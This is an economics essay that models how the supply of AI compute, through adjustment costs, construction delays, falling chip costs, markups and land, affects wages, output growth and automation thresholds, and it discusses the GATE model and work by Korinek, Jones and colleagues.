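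Today's rents don't show whether the real economy is above the threshold. An H100 rented out all year at $2.35 an hour earns about $20,600 before electricity costs, or 0.69 times a $30,000 purchase price. But people still do most bottleneck work, so the current rental price can be far above $A$.

### Costly, slow and cheaper expansion

Now let a unit of compute cost 0.5, and suppose the algorithm for repairs doesn't exist yet. The stock of compute is steady at 918 units, where the rental price of 0.165 just covers the cost of owning a unit. Output is 303, the wage is 1.52, and people spend 138 a year replacing worn-out compute.

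When the algorithm then unexpectedly becomes available, firms automate repairs at once because they have far more than 400 units. Output rises to 330, the wage drops to 1 and the rental price jumps to 0.25. How all three change after that depends on how supply responds.

In the simplest version, people can buy any amount of compute immediately at the old cost. The other three versions each change one thing:

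- **Costly expansion.** The last unit costs $c(1+x)$, where $x$ is yearly additions as a share of the stock. This is the mild formula that *GATE* uses for ordinary capital.
- **Delay.** Compute arrives two years after people pay for it. Earlier orders keep the stock steady in the meantime.
- **Falling cost.** The cost of new compute falls by 5 percent a year.

| Supply | Value of an installed unit at first | Investment at first | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years | Long-run growth |
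|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cost | 0.50 | 219 | 580 | 970 | 8.5% |
| Costly expansion | 0.70 | 220 | 460 | 620 | 4.3% |
| Two-year delay | 0.62 | 206 | 400 | 510 | 3.8% |
| Falling cost | 0.50 | 189 | 560 | 1,360 | Keeps rising |

The wage is 1 and the rental price is 0.25 in every row, from the first day. The economy already had enough compute to automate repairs, so the supply response affects only how fast output grows and what installed compute is worth. When expansion is costly or slow, owners of existing compute make a windfall of 23 to 40 percent.

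Costly expansion halves long-run growth because the economy has to keep adding compute quickly just to grow at all. The growth rate solves

$$\frac{A/c + x^2/2}{1+x} = r + d + 2g, \qquad x = g + d$$

The right-hand side is the return that people require when consumption grows at $g$, plus wear. The term $x^2/2$ is there because a larger stock makes later additions cheaper. With a two-year delay, investors also lose two years of interest before they earn anything, so

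$$\frac{A}{c} = (r + d + 2g)\,e^{2(r+2g)}$$

Both changes also raise the threshold, from 0.33 to 0.35 with the delay and to 0.38 with costly expansion. If expansion costs followed the much steeper formula that *GATE* uses for compute, the threshold would be 0.82, because replacing worn-out units would be expensive too. An economy with $A/c$ at 0.5 would then stop adding compute. If the extra costs applied only to growth beyond replacement, the threshold would stay at 0.33.

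A falling compute cost reduces investment at first because new compute loses resale value faster and people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. Consumption grows by only 6 percent a year at the start, but by 13 percent after five years and 22 percent after ten. Growth accelerates because each unit of output buys more compute every year.

An economy can also cross the threshold because compute gets cheaper. If compute costs 1 at first and its cost falls 5 percent a year, firms start to automate repairs after roughly 13 years.

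### How a new algorithm can make compute scarce

An economy can switch between being short of compute and being short of algorithms during the transition. One algorithmic advance can use up the spare compute, so another can't be put to use until more compute is available.

We can see this by adding a third task, care work. Output now depends equally on bookkeeping, repairs and care, and is the cube root of their product. There are 100 repairers and 100 carers, who can't change jobs, and 1,000 units of compute, which all go to bookkeeping. Then a new AI model arrives that can do repairs and care. It needs 2 units of compute to replace a repairer and 8 to replace a carer.

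At the old compute rental price of 0.072, replacing a carer would cost 0.57, less than the carer's wage of 0.72. But firms gain more from automating repairs. This draws compute away from bookkeeping and doubles the rental price, which raises the cost of replacing a carer to 1.16.

| | Output | Rental price of compute | Repairer's wage | Carer's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance, 1,000 units | 215 | 0.072 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
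| Just after it, 1,000 units | 262 | 0.146 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| When the stock reaches 1,400 units | 317 | 0.132 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| When the stock reaches 3,000 units | 529 | 0.132 | 0.26 | 1.06 |

Repairers go through an algorithm-binding transition and lose 60 percent of their pay at once. The transition for carers is compute-binding, and their wage rises until the compute stock reaches 1,400 units, when firms begin to automate care as well. After that, every known algorithm is in use, and further automation requires a new one.

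The length of the shortage depends on how fast supply grows. If the compute stock keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, adding the 400 extra units would take about four months. At 14 percent a year, the estimated normal growth of advanced chip capacity, it would take more than two and a half years. A model with a fixed path for compute would set the length of the shortage in advance and leave out the incentive that the doubled rental price gives investors to shorten it.

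The same advance can therefore raise carers' wages for a few months or several years. If compute prices jumped and carers' pay rose, an observer might conclude that AI had reached its limits when firms were only waiting for chips.

### Building ahead of an expected advance

If investors expect an advance in AI, they may build computing capacity before they need it, because expansion takes time or costs more when rushed. They would have no reason to build early if they could buy any amount of compute when they needed it at a constant cost.

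Suppose investors in the two-task economy, which starts with 918 units, expect the algorithm for repairs in two years and expand the stock to 1,600 units by the time it arrives.

| | Wage just before | Wage just after | Output just before | Output just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No building ahead, 918 units | 1.52 | 1 | 303 | 330 |
| Building ahead, 1,600 units | 2 | 1 | 400 | 500 |

Repairers gain from the expansion at first, because more bookkeeping makes repair work relatively scarce. Their pay then falls by 50 percent, instead of the 34 percent it would have fallen without the expansion. Over the whole period they still earn more than they would have without it, but nothing in their rising wages indicates that the cut is coming.

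Building compute before the algorithm arrives can change the type of transition. If the economy has only 225 units when the algorithm arrives, the wage is 0.75 and rises smoothly to 1 as the stock grows to 400. If investors have already built 900 units, the wage is 1.5 and drops to 1 the day the algorithm arrives. A forecast that wages won't fall suddenly therefore depends partly on investors not seeing the advance coming, or not being able to build in time.

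The investors risk a loss because, with 1,600 units and no algorithm for repairs, each unit rents for 0.125 a year but costs 0.165, a loss of 0.04. Once the algorithm arrives, each unit gains 0.085 a year. If it never arrives and nobody replaces worn-out compute, the stock falls back to 918 units in just under two years. An excess of chips therefore disappears fairly quickly, though a fab built for the same boom would stand idle for much longer.

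### What does *GATE* predict?

In *GATE*, the planner knows that full automation is coming, so it moves resources out of ordinary capital and into chips, fabs and data centres before AI produces much of value. Investment in compute can exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI released the model in March 2025. During automation, the world economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its historical average of about 3 percent a year.

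Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, simulated growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to be able to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The model also predicted 23 percent growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely.

Three further changes to the model were meant to slow growth. The planner ignored much of the value of research, was unsure how far automation would go, and couldn't move workers out of automated tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it passed 30 percent around full automation.

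None of these changes makes chips harder to produce. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the most important parameters are the returns to hardware and software research, the compute needed to train an AI that can do every task, and how early automation begins on the way to that AI. Adjustment costs aren't on that list, but Epoch AI plans a sensitivity analysis to clarify which parameters matter most. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called some of its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial.

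A rough calculation shows how much they could matter in the first year. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI. If all of this went into compute, the compute stock would grow as follows under the model's formula and preset starting stock.

| Adjustment costs | Growth of the compute stock in the first year |
|---|---|
| Mildest values in the model's range | 19-fold |
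| Presets | 6-fold |
| Harshest values in the range | 2.6-fold |

The quantity of compute is thus quite sensitive to adjustment costs, though the planner would also change its spending if those costs changed. The effect on automation in that year would be smaller, because the share of tasks that AI can do in the model depends on the logarithm of effective compute. The largest training run at the start is almost 11 orders of magnitude short of what full automation requires. Tripling compute closes only about half an order of magnitude of that gap, which may be why adjustment costs are missing from the list of important parameters. The effect would accumulate, though, if the shortfall recurred every year.

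Potlogea and Ho took the $25 trillion as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI, but said they couldn't fully explain the gap between the model and reality. They mentioned regulation, taxes, uncertainty and the inability of AI companies to capture all the benefits of their research. Using a planner in the model explains little of the gap by itself because, as Golub points out, a planner would make the same choices as a market that is sufficiently complete, except about research that benefits others.

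The model's cost of compute was also far too high for 2025, which makes the model weak evidence about how much companies should spend on compute. With the presets, $25 trillion buys only about a seventh of the compute that chipmakers sold that year.

### What if capital is slow to arrive?

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) test the supply response directly in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. They model the American economy up to 2030 and run the same AI scenarios with different elasticities of capital supply. Their main case uses an elasticity of 3 with respect to the rental price of capital.

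In their "substantial" scenario, AI performs 12 percent of the economy's work in 2030. In the "extreme" one, it performs almost half of today's cognitive work. The table compares GDP and the average wage in 2030 with their levels in an economy without AI.

| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme | Net return on capital, extreme |
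|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 10.3% |
| 3 | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 7.5% |
| Infinite | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% | 6.5% |

The elasticity affects the size of the GDP gain, and it can also determine whether wages rise or fall. AI makes production cheaper, and the gain goes to workers or to owners of capital. Labour initially earns 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, so each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital leaves wages about two-thirds of a percent lower than they would otherwise be.

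Wages rise only if the elasticity of capital supply is above a critical value, which is approximately

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{0.6}\left[0.4 - 0.5 + \psi\left(\frac{1-\rho}{a} - 0.5\right)\right]$$

Here $\psi$ is the share of AI use that replaces workers instead of assisting them, $\rho$ is the number of new human tasks per automated task, and $a$ is the log cost saving on each task. Workers fare worst when AI replaces many of them but saves little money.

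Korinek and colleagues give an example in which AI use is as widespread as in the substantial scenario, but 90 percent of it replaces workers and no new tasks appear. The formula then gives a critical elasticity of about 2.4. With an elasticity of 1, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP.

More elastic supply helps workers in these scenarios, whereas in the long run of Restrepo's model it can't raise wages above their cap. The two results are compatible because in 2030 people still do more than half of the cognitive work and all of the physical work, so extra machines make their work scarcer and more valuable. The same happens in the two-task economy while compute grows from 100 to 400 units.

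It is unclear which row of the table applies to AI. Korinek and colleagues chose an elasticity of 3 because it is half the value in an earlier study of how household wealth responds to returns over decades. That study concerns people's willingness to save, and chip factories could respond much more slowly. The limited evidence on chips suggests a short-run elasticity well below 1, which is worse for wages than any row in the table. But the model treats all capital as one good, and compute is only a small part of it. The supply of buildings, vehicles and ordinary machines may be easier to expand.

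The model also fixes in advance what AI can do each year. If scarce compute delayed better AI models too, as it does in *GATE*, both the gain in GDP and the pressure on wages would come later.

### Three ways to treat supply

The table compares three ways to treat supply in the two-task economy. "Assumed price" is the constant-cost version from the illustration.

| | Assumed quantity | Assumed price | Responsive supply |
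|---|---|---|---|
| What the modeller sets | Path of the compute stock | Cost of a new unit | Cost at each speed of expansion, construction time, pace of hardware progress |
| After a surprise advance | Rental price jumps, stock doesn't respond | Rental price jumps, stock starts to grow at once | Rental price and value of chips jump, stock responds slowly |
| Before an expected advance | Stock stays on its path | No reason to build early | Investors build early, so wages rise and then fall further |
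| Long-run growth | Equal to the assumed growth of compute | 8.5% | About 4%, or higher if hardware keeps getting cheaper |
| When compute stops growing | Only if the modeller assumes it | $A/c$ below 0.33 | $A/c$ below a higher threshold |

### Does supply change only the timing?

A defender of simpler models could say that these details affect when the economy reaches the long run, but not what it looks like there. In the illustration, this is true of the wage, which is 1, and labour's share, which goes to zero, with constant costs, costly expansion or a delay, provided that $A/c$ stays above the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly found that, with realistic parameter values, their predictions of explosive growth held up whether or not they included investment delays.

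A two-year delay in supplying compute permanently lowers the growth rate from 8.5 to 3.8 percent, because the economy has to wait for every round of new compute, not just the first.

The objection also fails near the threshold. If sellers charge 1.5 times what compute costs to make, buyers face an $A/c$ of 0.333 instead of 0.5, and growth falls from 8.5 percent to less than 0.2 percent. With a slightly higher markup, compute would stop growing, and people would keep some of the bottleneck work permanently.

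Hardware progress is the best defence of the objection. If compute keeps getting cheaper, $A/c$ eventually passes any threshold, and frictions and markups only delay this. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* says better technology will very likely make compute much cheaper. The defence fails if hardware reaches physical limits before $A/c$ passes the threshold.

An input that nobody can expand, such as land, changes the long-run outcome even when compute is cheap. *GATE* includes one that has no effect by default, but users can give it up to 30 percent of output. Suppose land earns 10 percent of income in the two-task economy. As compute grows, each unit has less land to work with, so the output from an extra unit keeps falling. If $A/c$, measured before land takes its share, is 0.5 when firms start to automate repairs, the combined pool of compute and labour grows about 22-fold from that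 point and then stops. The pool grows almost 1,500-fold if land earns 5 percent of income, and by only about a fifth if it earns 30 percent.

Labour's share still becomes small when land earns 10 percent, at about 2 percent of income. The difference is in the wage, which settles at

$$w = \alpha\, c\,(r+d)$$

where $\alpha$ is the compute needed to replace a worker. With $\alpha$ at 4 and $c$ at 0.5, this is 0.66. The wage now depends directly on what compute costs to supply. If that cost halves and then stays at its new level, the wage eventually halves too, because the cheaper compute competes with workers for the same land. Without land in the model, cheaper compute would have left the wage at 1.

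Scarce inputs of this kind also undermine the proof that workers gain from AI. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and notes that wages and income from scarce inputs combined would still rise. But a worker who owns no land would get none of the extra income from land.
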